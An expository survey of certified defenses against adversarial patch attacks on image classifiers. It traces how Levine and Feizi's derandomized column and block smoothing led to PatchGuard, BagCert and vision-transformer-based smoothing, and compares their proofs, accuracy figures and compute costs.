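# How later certified patch defenses built on Levine and Feizi's (De)Randomized Smoothing

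## How did Levine and Feizi prove that a patch cannot change the answer?

An adversarial patch is a small contiguous region of an image that an attacker can place anywhere and fill with any pixel values to make an image classifier give a wrong answer. In the physical world, the patch can be a printed sticker. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a banana on a table, and a standard classifier labelled the image "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added a specially printed sticker to the table, the classifier labelled the new image "toaster" with 99% confidence.

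Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi of the University of Maryland published derandomized smoothing, a defense against such patches, in 2020. It classifies many copies of an image, each showing only one narrow strip or small block, and takes the most common answer. A small patch can affect only a few of those copies, so a large enough lead in the vote proves that no patch of the stated size can change the result.

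The proof covers an attacker who knows the network and the defense, sees the image, and then overwrites pixels inside a single m×m square. The square may be on top of the object being classified. The guarantee also covers a patch of any other shape that fits inside the square, but not several separate patches or faint changes spread over the whole image.

### Why a proof, and what came before

The first defenses tried to find the patch and neutralise it. Local Gradient Smoothing does this by damping regions where pixel values change abruptly. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a patch of 42×42 pixels, about 2% of the image. Accuracy was 78% against an attack that ignored the defense. It fell to 14% when the attack took the smoothing into account, even though the patch could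 only be placed in the corners of the image. With a second defense, digital watermarking, accuracy fell from 56% to 13% when the attack took that defense into account.

Such a defense is empirical, meaning that it has withstood the attacks tried so far. Its measured accuracy under attack is an upper bound on its real robustness, because a better attack may lower it. A certified defense provides a lower bound that holds against every attack within the stated limits. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the defended model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which it also has a proof that no permitted patch changes the answer. The prediction must be correct as well as certified because a certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that wrong predictions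 can be certified too.

Chiang and colleagues built the first certified defense against patches on interval bound propagation. For one patch position, each pixel under the patch gets the interval from 0 to 1, which covers every value it could take, while all other pixels keep their actual values. Interval arithmetic carries these ranges through the network layer by layer to give each class a lowest and a highest possible score. If the correct class's lowest score is higher than every other class's highest score, no patch at that position can cause a misclassification. The check must be repeated for every possible position, and a 5×5 patch on a 32×32 image has 784 of them.

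The computed ranges are generally wider than the true ones, so the network needs special training to keep them narrow. This training takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, the best model of Chiang and colleagues certified 30.3% of images against 5×5 patches and correctly classified only 47.8% of unpatched images. They thought the method "unlikely to scale to ImageNet".

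Levine and Feizi had earlier defended against an attacker who alters a few pixels anywhere in the image, in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019). Their method keeps k random pixels, hides the rest, classifies what remains, and repeats this thousands of times. If Δ is the probability that a random selection includes at least one altered pixel, the attack can change any class's share of the votes by at most Δ, so a class with a share above 0.5 + Δ still wins after the attack.

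A 5×5 patch alters 25 pixels, so this older certificate applies to it, but poorly. With 25 of CIFAR-10's 1,024 pixels kept, Δ is about 0.46, and the winning class needs more than 96% of the votes. With 50 kept, Δ is about 0.72, and no majority is large enough. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) report that this method certified 13.3% of images with 25 pixels kept and none with 50.

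A compact patch is more likely to corrupt at least one pixel in a scattered set than in a block of the same number of adjacent pixels. In an 8×8 image with a 3×3 patch, four scattered pixels include a corrupted one with probability 0.46, whereas a 2×2 block overlaps the patch with probability 0.25.

### Strips, blocks and votes

In column smoothing, each copy of the image, or ablation, keeps one vertical strip of width s and hides everything else. The strip can start at any column and wraps around the right-hand edge, so an image w pixels wide has w ablations. To distinguish hidden pixels from black ones, Levine and Feizi replace the usual three colour channels with six channels (red, green, blue and the inverse of each). They set all six to zero for a hidden pixel, a combination that no real colour produces.

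A base classifier, an ordinary network that they train on such ablations, then processes each strip separately and votes for every class whose score reaches a threshold θ. It may vote for no class on a strip of blank background, or for two classes on an ambiguous strip. The defended model adds up the votes and returns the class with the most. If two classes tie, it returns the one that comes first in the list of labels.

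The proof needs only a count of the strips that a patch can touch. Suppose the patch covers columns i to i+m−1. A strip that starts at column x covers columns x to x+s−1, and the two overlap exactly when x lies between i−s+1 and i+m−1. That range contains m+s−1 starting positions, and wrapping around the edge does not alter the number. Every other strip shows the same pixels with or without the patch, so the base classifier casts the same votes on it. No class's total can therefore change by more than m+s−1. At worst the winner loses a vote on every touched strip and a single rival gains one on each, which shrinks the lead by 2(m+s−1). Writing n(c) for the votes of the winning class c, the answer is safe if, for every rival c′,

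n(c) ≥ n(c′) + 2(m + s − 1),

with one more vote on the right-hand side if c′ would win a tie.

CIFAR-10 images have 32 strip positions. A patch of width m = 5 touches 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 strips of width s = 4, so the top class must lead by at least 16 votes. If 22 strips vote "cat", 5 vote "dog" and the rest vote for other classes, the worst possible patch turns eight cat votes into dog votes, and "cat" still wins by 14 to 13. If the count were 21 to 5, the same patch would force a tie at 13, and the certificate would hold only because "cat" precedes "dog" in the label list.

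On ImageNet, there are 299 positions, with m = 42 and s = 25. A patch touches 66 strips, so the winning class must lead by at least 132 votes. If each strip produces one vote and only two classes receive votes, the winner needs at least 216 of the 299.

Block smoothing keeps an s×s square instead of a strip. The same reasoning applies both horizontally and vertically, so a patch touches (m+s−1)² blocks and the top class needs a lead of 2(m+s−1)² votes, plus one where a tie would go to the rival. On CIFAR-10 the best block size was 12, at which a patch touches 256 of 1,024 positions, or a quarter of the votes. Columns of width 4 have the same fraction and keep a similar number of pixels. Yet columns certified slightly more validation images (58.1% against 56.1%) and needed 32 passes through the network, compared with 1,024 for blocks.

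A NeurIPS reviewer of *(De)Randomized Smoothing* (2020) objected that its theorems were "simple counting arguments". They are, and this has practical advantages. The proof assumes nothing about how the base classifier works internally, so it applies to any network. The patch size m enters only in the final comparison, so the same votes can be used to check the guarantee for every m.

### What removing the randomness gained

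There are about 4×10⁷³ ways to choose 45 pixels from a 28×28 image, so the older method, random-pixel ablation, could only sample them. Levine and Feizi estimate that this takes 10,000 to 100,000 passes through the model, and the resulting certificate holds only with high probability. Randomized smoothing with added noise still has both problems. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), it takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes per image, and up to about 0.1% of its certificates may be false. Column smoothing on CIFAR-10 has only 32 possible ablations, so the model can classify them all and the certificate is exact.

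Exact counting also certified more images. On CIFAR-10 validation images, with one vote per strip and no abstentions, column smoothing certified 57.4%, against 50.4% for a version that sampled its strips at random. Sampling error probably explains little of the gap. With the 10,000 samples that Levine and Feizi drew, the error on a vote share near 75% is under one percentage point, less than a single strip's share of the vote. More of the gap arose because the randomized version followed the usual practice of estimating only the winner's share and treating all remaining votes as if they went to one other class, whereas exact counting uses the runner-up's actual vote count.

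They also allow abstention without any extra statistical penalty. This helped greatly on MNIST, a set of 28×28 images of handwritten digits, where many strips are entirely black. The threshold raised certified accuracy on validation images from 22.2% to 53.2%. On CIFAR-10, it added less than one percentage point.

### The 2020 results

The test results below show certified accuracy with clean accuracy in brackets. The timings are for column smoothing on NVIDIA 2080 Ti cards.

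| Dataset and patch | Chiang and colleagues | Levine and Feizi | Passes per image | GPU-seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5×5 | 60.4% (92.0%) | 52.4% (96.5%) | 28 | 0.001 |
| CIFAR-10, 5×5 | 30.3% (47.8%) | 57.6% (83.8%) | 32 | 0.006 |
| ImageNet, 42×42 | none | 13.9% (44.6%) | 299 | 2.5 |

The 27-point gain on CIFAR-10 comes partly from a stronger network. Levine and Feizi used ResNet-18, a standard deep network, while Chiang and colleagues used a much simpler one with five convolutional layers. But Levine and Feizi could use the stronger network because of their certificate. Chiang and colleagues estimated that training even their own large model against all patch positions would take almost 15 days, so they used a sample of positions instead. On MNIST, where small networks suffice, interval bounds still did better by eight points.

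The ImageNet figure of 13.9% was the first certified accuracy against patch attacks reported on that dataset. It was measured on 1,000 test images, so it is uncertain by a percentage point or two. Local Gradient Smoothing retained about the same accuracy under attack, 14%, but only the 13.9% is guaranteed to hold against any future attack of the same size.

The certified accuracy is still low, and so is the clean accuracy. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) report in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* that an undefended ResNet-50, the architecture Levine and Feizi adapted for ImageNet, reaches 76.1%, so the defense lowered accuracy on ordinary images by more than 30 points. Some of the shortfall in certified accuracy was due to training, since Salman and colleagues later got 18.3% from the same method with a retrained ResNet-50. Inference was also slow. Certifying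 1,000 ImageNet images took four GPUs more than ten minutes, because each image needs one pass for every column of pixels.

The required margin is the hardest of these limits to avoid. Wider strips show the base classifier more of the object, but a patch then touches more of them. On CIFAR-10, increasing the width from 4 to 11 raised clean accuracy from 84.0% to 92.3% on validation images and cut certified accuracy from 58.1% to 45.1%. At width 11, the winning class must lead by 30 votes out of 32, and at width 12 only a unanimous vote would be enough. Patch shape also matters because a flat, wide patch can cross nearly every column. The rule is also stricter than necessary because it assumes the attacker can change the margin by two votes on every touched strip, even if that strip had already voted for the rival class. Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch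 Attacks on Image Classifiers*, gained about three points from the same model by counting more carefully.

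## How did PatchGuard and BagCert certify more images from local votes?

Column smoothing runs its classifier 299 times per ImageNet image, and almost all of that work is repeated because neighbouring strips share all but one of their pixel columns. A convolutional network can produce many local votes in a single run if each vote depends on only a small part of the image.

Such a network slides small filters over the image, layer after layer, and ends with a grid of local outputs, each a list of class scores. The receptive field of an output is the part of the image that can influence it. Every filter wider than one pixel enlarges the receptive field. After two layers of 3×3 filters, an output depends on a 5×5 area, but with one 3×3 layer and one 1×1 layer, it depends on only a 3×3 area. ResNet-50's receptive field is 483×483 pixels, larger than the 224×224 image, so even a small patch can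 influence most of the local outputs.

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built BagNet to make a network's decisions easier to explain. They replaced many of ResNet-50's 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, so that BagNet adds up evidence from small regions without regard to their arrangement. With 33×33 receptive fields, BagNet included the correct ImageNet class in its top five answers for 87.6% of images.

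Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, turned this network into a patch defense. If the network's receptive fields are r pixels wide and neighbouring ones start d pixels apart, a patch of width m reaches at most (m + r − 1)/d of its outputs in each direction, rounded up. With d = 1 and r equal to the strip width s, this is Levine and Feizi's m + s − 1.

BagNet-17, the version with 17×17 receptive fields, produces a 26×26 grid of outputs spaced 8 pixels apart. A 32×32 patch affects at most a 6×6 block of outputs, or 36 of 676, about 5%. In column smoothing, a patch of the same relative size affects 22% of the strips. BagNet-17 is also about as fast as an ordinary ResNet-50. Xiang and colleagues measured 12 milliseconds per image for each, against 388 for column smoothing. However, BagNet-17 is less accurate because each output depends on only a 17×17 square of the image. Without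 any defense, it classifies 56.5% of ImageNet images correctly, about 20 percentage points below ResNet-50.

### Limiting what each corrupted output can do

A small receptive field does not give a certificate by itself. BagNet averages local scores that have no upper limit, so a patch that affects only a few of them can still determine the prediction by making them very large. Xiang and colleagues found that attacks on ResNet-50 produce such extreme scores.

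*Clipped BagNet* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) dealt with this by squeezing every local score into the range from −1 to 1. A patch that reaches k outputs can then put a rival class at most 2k ahead of the correct class on those outputs, so the answer is safe when the correct class leads every rival by more than 2k on the untouched outputs. Levine and Feizi describe this as concurrent work similar to their block smoothing. Clipped BagNet certified 7.1% of ImageNet images against the 2% patch, about half as many as column smoothing.

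Xiang and colleagues place both methods in one framework, in which a network with a small receptive field produces local outputs and a secure rule combines them. They treat classifying strips one at a time as a slow way to get a small receptive field, and majority voting as one secure rule. In *Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Xiang and Mittal later listed eight defenses that fit this framework, including derandomized smoothing, BagCert and smoothed vision transformers.

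The framework describes these classifiers well, but it does not supply their proofs. PatchGuard's own method of combining votes, robust masking, has a detection threshold, and switching detection off turns the strip-based version into derandomized smoothing. The bound from the masking proof then becomes infinite, but Levine and Feizi's certificate still works because it relies on the limit of one vote per strip.

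### How robust masking works

Robust masking handles each class separately. It sets the class's negative scores to zero, slides a window over the grid to find where the remaining scores have the highest sum, and removes the scores in that window. The model then predicts the class with the highest remaining total. The window must cover every output that a patch can reach, so the defender has to fix a maximum patch size in advance.

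Suppose an attacker wants to promote a wrong class. That class has a total score of t over the outputs that the patch cannot reach, and the attacker gives it a total of e in the region the patch can reach. The defense removes the window with the highest total, e′. Because the attacked region is one of the candidate windows, e′ is at least as large as e. The wrong class is therefore left with t + e − e′, which is at most t, however large the attacker makes the scores.

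The correct class can lose more, because the attacker can reduce its scores to zero throughout the reachable region and the defense then removes the strongest window among the remaining scores. The image is certified if, for every patch position, the correct class's total score after both losses is at least as high as any wrong class's total outside the attacked region.

Masking also removes evidence from unattacked images, but this lowers accuracy only slightly when many regions support the same answer. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, always removing a window lowered BagNet-17's clean accuracy from 95.5% to 95.0%.

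### Where PatchGuard's gains came from

Xiang and colleagues applied masking to Levine and Feizi's strip-based network and to BagNet-17, and called the masked versions Mask-DS and Mask-BN. The table shows certified accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets, for the 2% patch on ImageNet and a 5×5 patch on CIFAR-10.

| Defense | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Column smoothing | 14.0% (44.4%) | 56.2% (83.9%) |
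| Mask-DS | 15.7% (43.6%) | 57.7% (84.6%) |
| Mask-BN, ordinary training | 13.3% (54.4%) | 31.7% (82.6%) |
| Mask-BN, training with masks | 26.0% (54.6%) | 47.3% (83.9%) |

With the same network, masking added less than two points on either dataset. Part of the CIFAR-10 gain came from replacing votes with the network's confidence in each class. When Xiang and colleagues masked plain votes instead, they certified 56.8%, only 0.6 points more than column smoothing. Levine and Feizi had reported 57.6% for column smoothing, which is higher than Xiang and colleagues' baseline and only slightly lower than the Mask-DS result.

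An independent comparison by Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, found an even smaller effect. They trained new models on CIFAR-10, and their best masked model certified 57.2% of images, compared with 57.1% for the same model without masking. Masking helped when the strips were rows but not when they were columns.

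The much larger ImageNet gain, from 14.0% to 26.0%, depended on training. With ordinary training, masking on BagNet-17 certified 13.3%, no more than column smoothing. Xiang and colleagues then trained the network for another 20 epochs while hiding the 6×6 window of outputs that most strongly supported the correct class. This made the network use evidence from elsewhere in the image, as the certificate requires, and nearly doubled certified accuracy.

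This training is possible because BagNet computes all its local outputs in one pass, so the training procedure can find the strongest window and hide it. In column smoothing, running every strip at every training step would take too much computation, so Levine and Feizi train on one strip position at a time.

BagNet did worse than column smoothing on CIFAR-10 because the images are small. Xiang and colleagues enlarged them from 32×32 to 192×192 pixels, so a 17×17 receptive field covers an area smaller than 3×3 pixels in the original image. They note that people cannot recognise most regions this small either.

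### BagCert's more careful count

Metzen and Yatsura returned to plain votes in their defense, BagCert. It uses a BagNet-like network whose last step turns each region's score for each class into a 0 or a 1, so a region can vote for one class, several or none, as in derandomized smoothing. Let R be the largest number of regions whose votes a patch can change. Their Condition 3.3 certifies an image if the correct class leads every other class by more than 2R votes. With R = m + s − 1, this is Levine and Feizi's rule for columns, apart from the treatment of ties.

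Condition 3.2 drops the assumption that every vote within the patch's reach had favoured the correct class. For each patch position l, it excludes the R(l) votes that the patch can reach and requires the correct class to lead by more than R(l) among the rest.

Metzen and Yatsura illustrate the difference with a patch that reaches three votes. The correct class leads by 5 overall, which is less than 2 × 3 = 6, so Condition 3.3 fails. But the three reachable votes contribute only +1 to that lead, and the others contribute +4. The worst attack changes the +1 to −3, so the correct class still wins by 1 and Condition 3.2 certifies the image.

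Their example has a single patch position, but Xiang and colleagues give one with the same numbers that covers every position. Eleven votes in a row are C C W C C W C C W C C, where C is correct and W is wrong, and the patch can corrupt any three adjacent votes. Correct votes lead 8 to 3. Any three adjacent votes include one that is already wrong, so the attacker can flip at most two correct votes, and correct votes still win 6 to 5.

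Condition 3.2 has no advantage over Condition 3.3 if the patch can cover a full-sized region in which every vote favours the correct class over its closest rival. On CIFAR-10, a 5×5 patch intersects eight neighbouring strips of width 4. These strips overlap heavily, so their votes will often agree, which may be why using the position of the patch helped column smoothing so little.

On plain votes, PatchGuard's robust masking certifies every image that BagCert's Condition 3.2 does, because masking removes at most R(l) further votes from the correct class, while Condition 3.2 assumes that a rival gains R(l) votes. BagCert's advantages are that its check is simple, takes little compute, and allows the network to be trained directly for a large lead, not that its certificate is stronger.

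### Training for the certificate

BagCert's loss, the quantity that training reduces, comes from Condition 3.3. For one fixed patch size, the natural loss would be 1 if the lead is too small to certify the image and 0 if it is large enough. Metzen and Yatsura average this over all values of R from zero up to a chosen maximum. Apart from constants, the result is

loss = −min(lead / N, M),

where N is the total number of votes, the lead is measured against the closest rival, and M is twice the largest share of votes that a patch may reach. Training rewards a larger lead until it reaches M, and nothing beyond that. The network can then improve on other images instead of making an already safe one safer.

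BagCert's best CIFAR-10 model has 1,024 votes, 7×7 receptive fields and M = 0.5. This value of M corresponds to a maximum of 256 reachable votes, the number within reach of a 10×10 patch. A single model can therefore cover a range of patch sizes, and this one still certified some images against 10×10 patches.

Converting scores to votes makes the network hard to train, because a small change in a score usually leaves the vote unchanged and so provides no gradient. BagCert therefore uses hard 0 or 1 votes to make predictions, but uses the slope of a smooth curve to update the network.

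On CIFAR-10, BagCert certified 60% of images against 5×5 patches, with 86% clean accuracy. Under Condition 3.3, its balance of clean and certified accuracy was close to that of block smoothing, despite the different network and training. Condition 3.2 added the three points that put it ahead. The true robustness is probably higher than 60%, because the certificate counts every vote in the reachable region as lost. When Metzen and Yatsura attacked the model, they found votes near the edge of that region much harder to flip than votes in the middle.

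On ImageNet, the same trained network certified 18.9% of images under Condition 3.3 and 22.9% under Condition 3.2. This was more than the first version of PatchGuard achieved, but less than the 26.0% in its final version.

BagCert took 43 seconds on one GPU to certify all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 788 seconds for block smoothing and 28 for column smoothing. BagCert was slower than column smoothing, despite needing one pass per image instead of 32, because its network is much larger. Metzen and Yatsura list 38 million parameters for the 7×7 model and 11 million for column smoothing. The single pass saves time on larger images. BagCert needed about seven minutes for 50,000 ImageNet images, or 8 milliseconds each, while Levine and Feizi needed 2.5 GPU-seconds per image on different hardware.

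### Does column smoothing fail against wide patches?

Metzen and Yatsura did not accept column smoothing as a general defense, despite its speed. They argued that an attacker has no reason to prefer a square patch to a short, wide one that crosses more columns. Levine and Feizi's formula supports this argument. The table gives the lead that the winning class needs on CIFAR-10, apart from ties, for three patches of 24 or 25 pixels. Its last column uses Condition 3.3.

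| Patch, width × height | Columns, s = 4 (32 votes) | Rows, s = 4 (32 votes) | Blocks, s = 12 (1,024 votes) | BagCert, 7×7 field (1,024 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 16 | 16 | 512 | 242 |
| 12×2 | 30 | 10 | 598 | 288 |
| 24×1 | 54 (impossible) | 8 | 768 | 420 |

Column smoothing needs a nearly unanimous vote to certify an image against the 12×2 patch, and it cannot certify any image against the 24×1 patch. Its measured certified accuracy fell close to zero for both shapes, whereas BagCert certified at least 40% of images for every 24-pixel patch shape.

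The problem also affects ImageNet. A patch of 126×14 pixels has the same area as the usual 42×42 square, but it touches 150 strips of width 25. The winning class would then need a lead of 300 votes, which is impossible because there are only 299. PatchGuard's BagNet version is much less sensitive to shape. Against patches of roughly 2,100 to 2,300 pixels, with shapes ranging from 16×144 to 144×16, it certified between 11.7% and 15.3% of ImageNet images, compared with 14.2% for a square.

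None of this contradicts Levine and Feizi's theorem, but their 57.6% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 applies only to patches that fit inside a 5×5 square, not to every patch of about 25 pixels.

Row smoothing handles wide patches easily but fails against tall ones, for the same reason that column smoothing fails against wide ones. A defender who doesn't know the patch's shape in advance would need both, and a rule for choosing between them when they disagree. Zhou and colleagues settle disagreements by taking the majority answer of row, column and block smoothing. For every patch position, they work out which answers each method could give, and certify the image if every combination leaves the original answer in the majority. This certified 57.8% of CIFAR-10 images against 5×5 patches, but they tested only square patches. Against a 12×2 patch, the column vote would offer almost no protection,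 so the row and block votes would usually both have to keep the original answer. The combination also needs 1,088 passes per image instead of 32.

Block smoothing alone handles unusual shapes better, although the table shows that certifying an image against a 24×1 patch still requires a lead of three quarters of the votes. Its main drawback is the amount of computation. A 224×224 image has 50,176 possible blocks, and Salman and colleagues considered classifying all of them impractical. They made the method practical by using faster networks and skipping most block positions, but the share of ImageNet images it certified against square patches was still up to five percentage points lower than with column smoothing.

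## Why did vision transformers make the same certificate stronger and faster?

The proof behind column smoothing depends only on vote counts, so a base classifier that recognises single strips more reliably will certify more images without a new proof. Salman and colleagues kept the strips, the vote and the lead required for certification, but replaced the convolutional base classifier with a vision transformer. For patches covering 2% of an ImageNet image, certified accuracy rose from 14.0% to 38.3%, above PatchGuard's 26.0%.

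Salman and colleagues use images 224 pixels wide, strips 19 pixels wide and a patch 32 pixels wide. A patch therefore touches 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of the 224 strips, and the winning class must lead by more than 100 votes. Each strip casts exactly one vote and cannot abstain. They also dropped the six-channel code for hidden pixels, because painting those pixels black worked just as well.

### How a transformer handles a mostly hidden image

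A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, usually 16×16 pixels, which gives a 14×14 grid for a 224×224 image. It turns each square into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the square's contents and position. The tokens then pass through layers of self-attention. Each layer updates every token with information from all the others, using weights it computes from the tokens themselves.

A 19-pixel-wide strip leaves more than 90% of the image black, but a convolutional network still runs its filters over the whole image. Each filter covers only a small neighbourhood, so information from the top of the strip takes many layers to reach the bottom. A vision transformer's self-attention connects all the visible tokens in the first layer and can give the blank ones little weight.

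This reasoning led Salman and colleagues to try transformers, and their measurements are consistent with it. ViT-S, a small vision transformer, was up to 12 percentage points more accurate on single ImageNet strips than ResNet-50, a convolutional network of similar size. The measurements don't explain this advantage, and Li, Zhang and Xie still considered the reason unclear in *ViP*, a later defense of the same type.

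### Where the 24 points came from

The table gives ImageNet accuracy for the 2% patch. Salman and colleagues trained the models in every row except the first, using 19-pixel strips.

| Base classifier | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, as first reported | 26 million | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| ResNet-50, retrained | 26 million | 51.5% | 18.3% |
| ViT-S | 22 million | 63.5% | 31.6% |
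| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 126 million | 61.4% | 28.1% |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 69.3% | 38.3% |

The first four points did not require a transformer. Salman and colleagues found that ResNets trained on strips overfit badly, so they used an earlier checkpoint instead of the final one. They also started from weights pretrained on whole ImageNet images.

Switching from the retrained ResNet-50 to ViT-S added 13.3 points of certified accuracy, and moving to the larger ViT-B added another 6.7. Size alone does not explain the gains, since ViT-B's certified accuracy was ten points higher than that of a convolutional network with 50% more parameters.

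The 13.3-point gap overstates the architecture's contribution, however, because 19-pixel strips suit the transformer much better than they suit ResNet-50. When Salman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 37-pixel strips, it certified 27% of images. Better training and a wider strip had nearly doubled the 2020 result with the original architecture. ViT-S gained at most 1.3 points from wider training strips. With each network at its best width, the gap shrank to six points.

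The networks also started from different pretrained weights, with the transformers using DeiT weights and the ResNets using weights from the standard TorchVision library. Without any defense, ViT-S classifies 79.9% of ImageNet images correctly and ResNet-50 classifies 76.1%, so the transformer was already more accurate before it was trained on strips.

Independent experiments in *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* make the architecture look even less decisive. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) used the same recipe to train several networks for column smoothing. With 25-pixel strips, ViT-S certified 28.6%, compared with 24.7% for ResNet-50. Among the larger networks, however, the convolutional ResNeXt-101 certified 36.0%, more than the 31.1% for ViT-B, which is about the same size. With 19-pixel strips, their ViT-B certified 28.7%, almost ten points less than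 Salman and colleagues got from the same architecture at the same width, so the training recipe can evidently matter as much as the network.

The differences were smaller on CIFAR-10. Against 4×4 patches, Salman and colleagues certified 59.0% of images with ResNet-50, 63.8% with ViT-S and 67.6% with ViT-B. Their table also lists 56.2% for the original column smoothing under the 4×4 heading, but the PatchGuard paper gives that figure for 5×5 patches, so only the comparisons among Salman and colleagues' own models are reliable.

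### Wider strips at almost no cost

Salman and colleagues then ran their ViT-B, trained on 19-pixel strips, on 37-pixel strips without retraining it. Clean accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.2%, while certified accuracy barely changed, from 38.3% to 38.2%.

Widening the strips had two opposing effects on certified accuracy, which cancelled out. A 2% patch touches 68 of the wider strips instead of 50, so the winning class needs a lead of 137 votes instead of 101 to be certified. But each strip also shows more of the object, so more strips vote for the correct class and its lead grows. Clean accuracy benefits from these extra votes and doesn't require the larger lead, since the correct class only has to get the most votes.

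Salman and colleagues confirmed that transformers did not remove the steep loss Levine and Feizi had found when they widened strips on CIFAR-10. Eleven pixels is a third of the width of a CIFAR-10 image, while 37 pixels is only a sixth of the width of an ImageNet image, which leaves some room for dissenting votes.

The resulting clean accuracy is only three points below that of an undefended ResNet-50, the comparison Salman and colleagues emphasise. An undefended ViT-B reaches 81.8%, so someone who would otherwise deploy that network loses more than eight points by using the defense. Salman and colleagues expect larger losses on images where the detail that identifies the object is confined to one small region, because most strips will not include it.

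### Dropping hidden tokens and skipping strips

Salman and colleagues timed these models on a batch of 1,024 ImageNet images, with 19-pixel strips.

| Model | Strips per image | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-50 | none | 0.67 |
| Undefended ViT-B | none | 0.95 |
| Smoothed ResNet-50 | 224 | 149.5 |
| Smoothed ViT-B | 224 | 31.5 |
| Smoothed ViT-B, every tenth strip | 23 | 3.2 |

The smoothed ResNet-50 takes 223 times as long as the undefended one, which is almost exactly the time needed for one full pass per strip. The smoothed ViT-B takes only 33 times as long as its undefended version because it skips most of the hidden area.

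A transformer accepts any number of tokens, so before the first attention layer, the defense can delete every token whose square is entirely black. The remaining tokens keep their positions, and Salman and colleagues found that deleting the black ones hardly changed accuracy. The proof still holds because the defense blacks out the image before it makes the tokens. A square on the edge of the strip therefore contributes only its visible pixels, and each vote still depends on only one strip.

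For N tokens of d numbers each, the work in a layer grows roughly as

N²d + Nd²,

where the first term is the attention and the second the ordinary layers that process tokens one by one. Because d is larger than N, the second term dominates and the cost falls about in proportion to the number of tokens. A 19-pixel strip usually overlaps two of the grid's 14 columns, which leaves 28 tokens out of 196, or one in seven. The measured saving for ViT-B was a factor of 6.8. Wider strips give some of this back: at 37 pixels, the same batch takes 58.7 seconds.

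The other speedup comes from using only every tenth strip, a stride of 10. Neighbouring strips overlap so heavily that a sample of them preserves most of the information in the full vote. Striding works with any network and makes convolutional ones ten times faster too. With both changes, the time falls from 149.5 seconds to 3.2. The transformer itself accounts for the remaining factor of just under five, even though it has three times as many parameters as ResNet-50.

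These times were measured on an A100 GPU and exclude data loading. They are not comparable with the 2.5 GPU-seconds per image that Levine and Feizi needed in 2020, because newer hardware and smaller images had already made the same method about 17 times faster. Salman and colleagues' smoothed ResNet-50, which uses that method, takes 0.15 seconds per image.

### Why the strided model certifies 1% and 2% patches equally often

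With a stride of 10, ViT-B has a clean accuracy of 68.3% and certifies 36.9% of images against both the 1% and 2% patches. The model that uses every strip certifies 43.8% against the 1% patch.

The cause is rounding. If the defense uses only every s-th strip, a patch no longer touches m + b − 1 strips of width b, but at most

(m + b − 1)/s, rounded up.

For the 1% patch, 23 pixels wide, this is 41/10, which rounds up to 5. For the 2% patch it is 50/10, exactly 5. Both require a lead of more than 10 votes out of 23, so the same images pass. The 3% patch, 39 pixels wide, can touch 6 strips, and certified accuracy drops to 31.4%. Rounding raises the required lead most at 1%, from 37% of the votes to 48%, compared with 45% to 48% at 2%.

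Salman and colleagues' appendix on striding confirms that they round up, but the formula printed there has the stride s in place of the strip width b, which must be a mistake. As printed, it would give 4, 5 and 5 touched strips for the three patches, so the 2% and 3% results would be the ones that coincide.

The count also depends on the strips being evenly spaced, but the 224-pixel width is not a multiple of the 10-pixel stride. If strips wrap around the edge, as they do in the full method, the last one starts at pixel 220, four pixels before the first. A 32-pixel patch on the left edge then touches six strips. To be safe, certification should use the lead applied to 3% patches, which only 31.4% of images reach. A stride of 7 or 14 avoids the problem because it divides the width evenly.

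### What better pretraining added

Two further defenses kept the same vote and required lead but changed how the transformer learns to interpret a strip. The table shows certified accuracy for the 2% ImageNet patch, with clean accuracy in brackets. Every row uses ViT-B and every strip position.

| Training of ViT-B | 19-pixel strips | 37-pixel strips |
|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues | 38.3% (69.3%) | 38.2% (73.2%) |
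| Chen and colleagues, plain fine-tuning | 28.7% (66.9%) | 31.9% (74.7%) |
| Chen and colleagues, ECViT | 40.7% (73.5%) | 41.7% (78.6%) |
| Li and colleagues, ViP | 40.3% (70.4%) | 40.4% (75.8%) |

Chen and colleagues, who call their defense ECViT, reasoned that guessing a whole image from one thin strip is too hard to learn in one go, so they trained the network on progressively harder tasks. It first receives 60% of the image and reconstructs tokens for the whole image while naming the class. Next it receives a band covering 30% and reconstructs the surrounding 60%. In the last stage it receives only a strip of the final width and reconstructs the 30% around it. A separate pretrained network supplies the correct tokens. Chen and colleagues then fine-tune ECViT on strips in the ordinary way. The whole schedule lasts 120 epochs, the same as for their plain ViT-B.

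With 37-pixel strips, ECViT certified almost ten points more than the plain ViT-B. The gradual schedule accounts for about three of those points, since using only the first stage before fine-tuning gave 38.8% and using all three gave 41.7%. The other seven come from reconstruction training itself or from another change made at the same time, computing attention only within the visible strip. This is much like dropping hidden tokens, whereas the plain ViT-B also processes the black area. Chen and colleagues argue that the black area harms accuracy as well as speed, but Salman and colleagues saw almost no difference in accuracy when they removed it.

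ECViT's gain shrinks to 3.5 points of certified accuracy and 5.4 points of clean accuracy when measured against Salman and colleagues' ViT-B. With the smaller ViT-S, ECViT's best certified accuracy was 30.1%, below the 31.9% that Salman and colleagues obtained with the same architecture and 25-pixel strips. Much of ECViT's advantage over its own baseline is therefore due to the weakness of that baseline.

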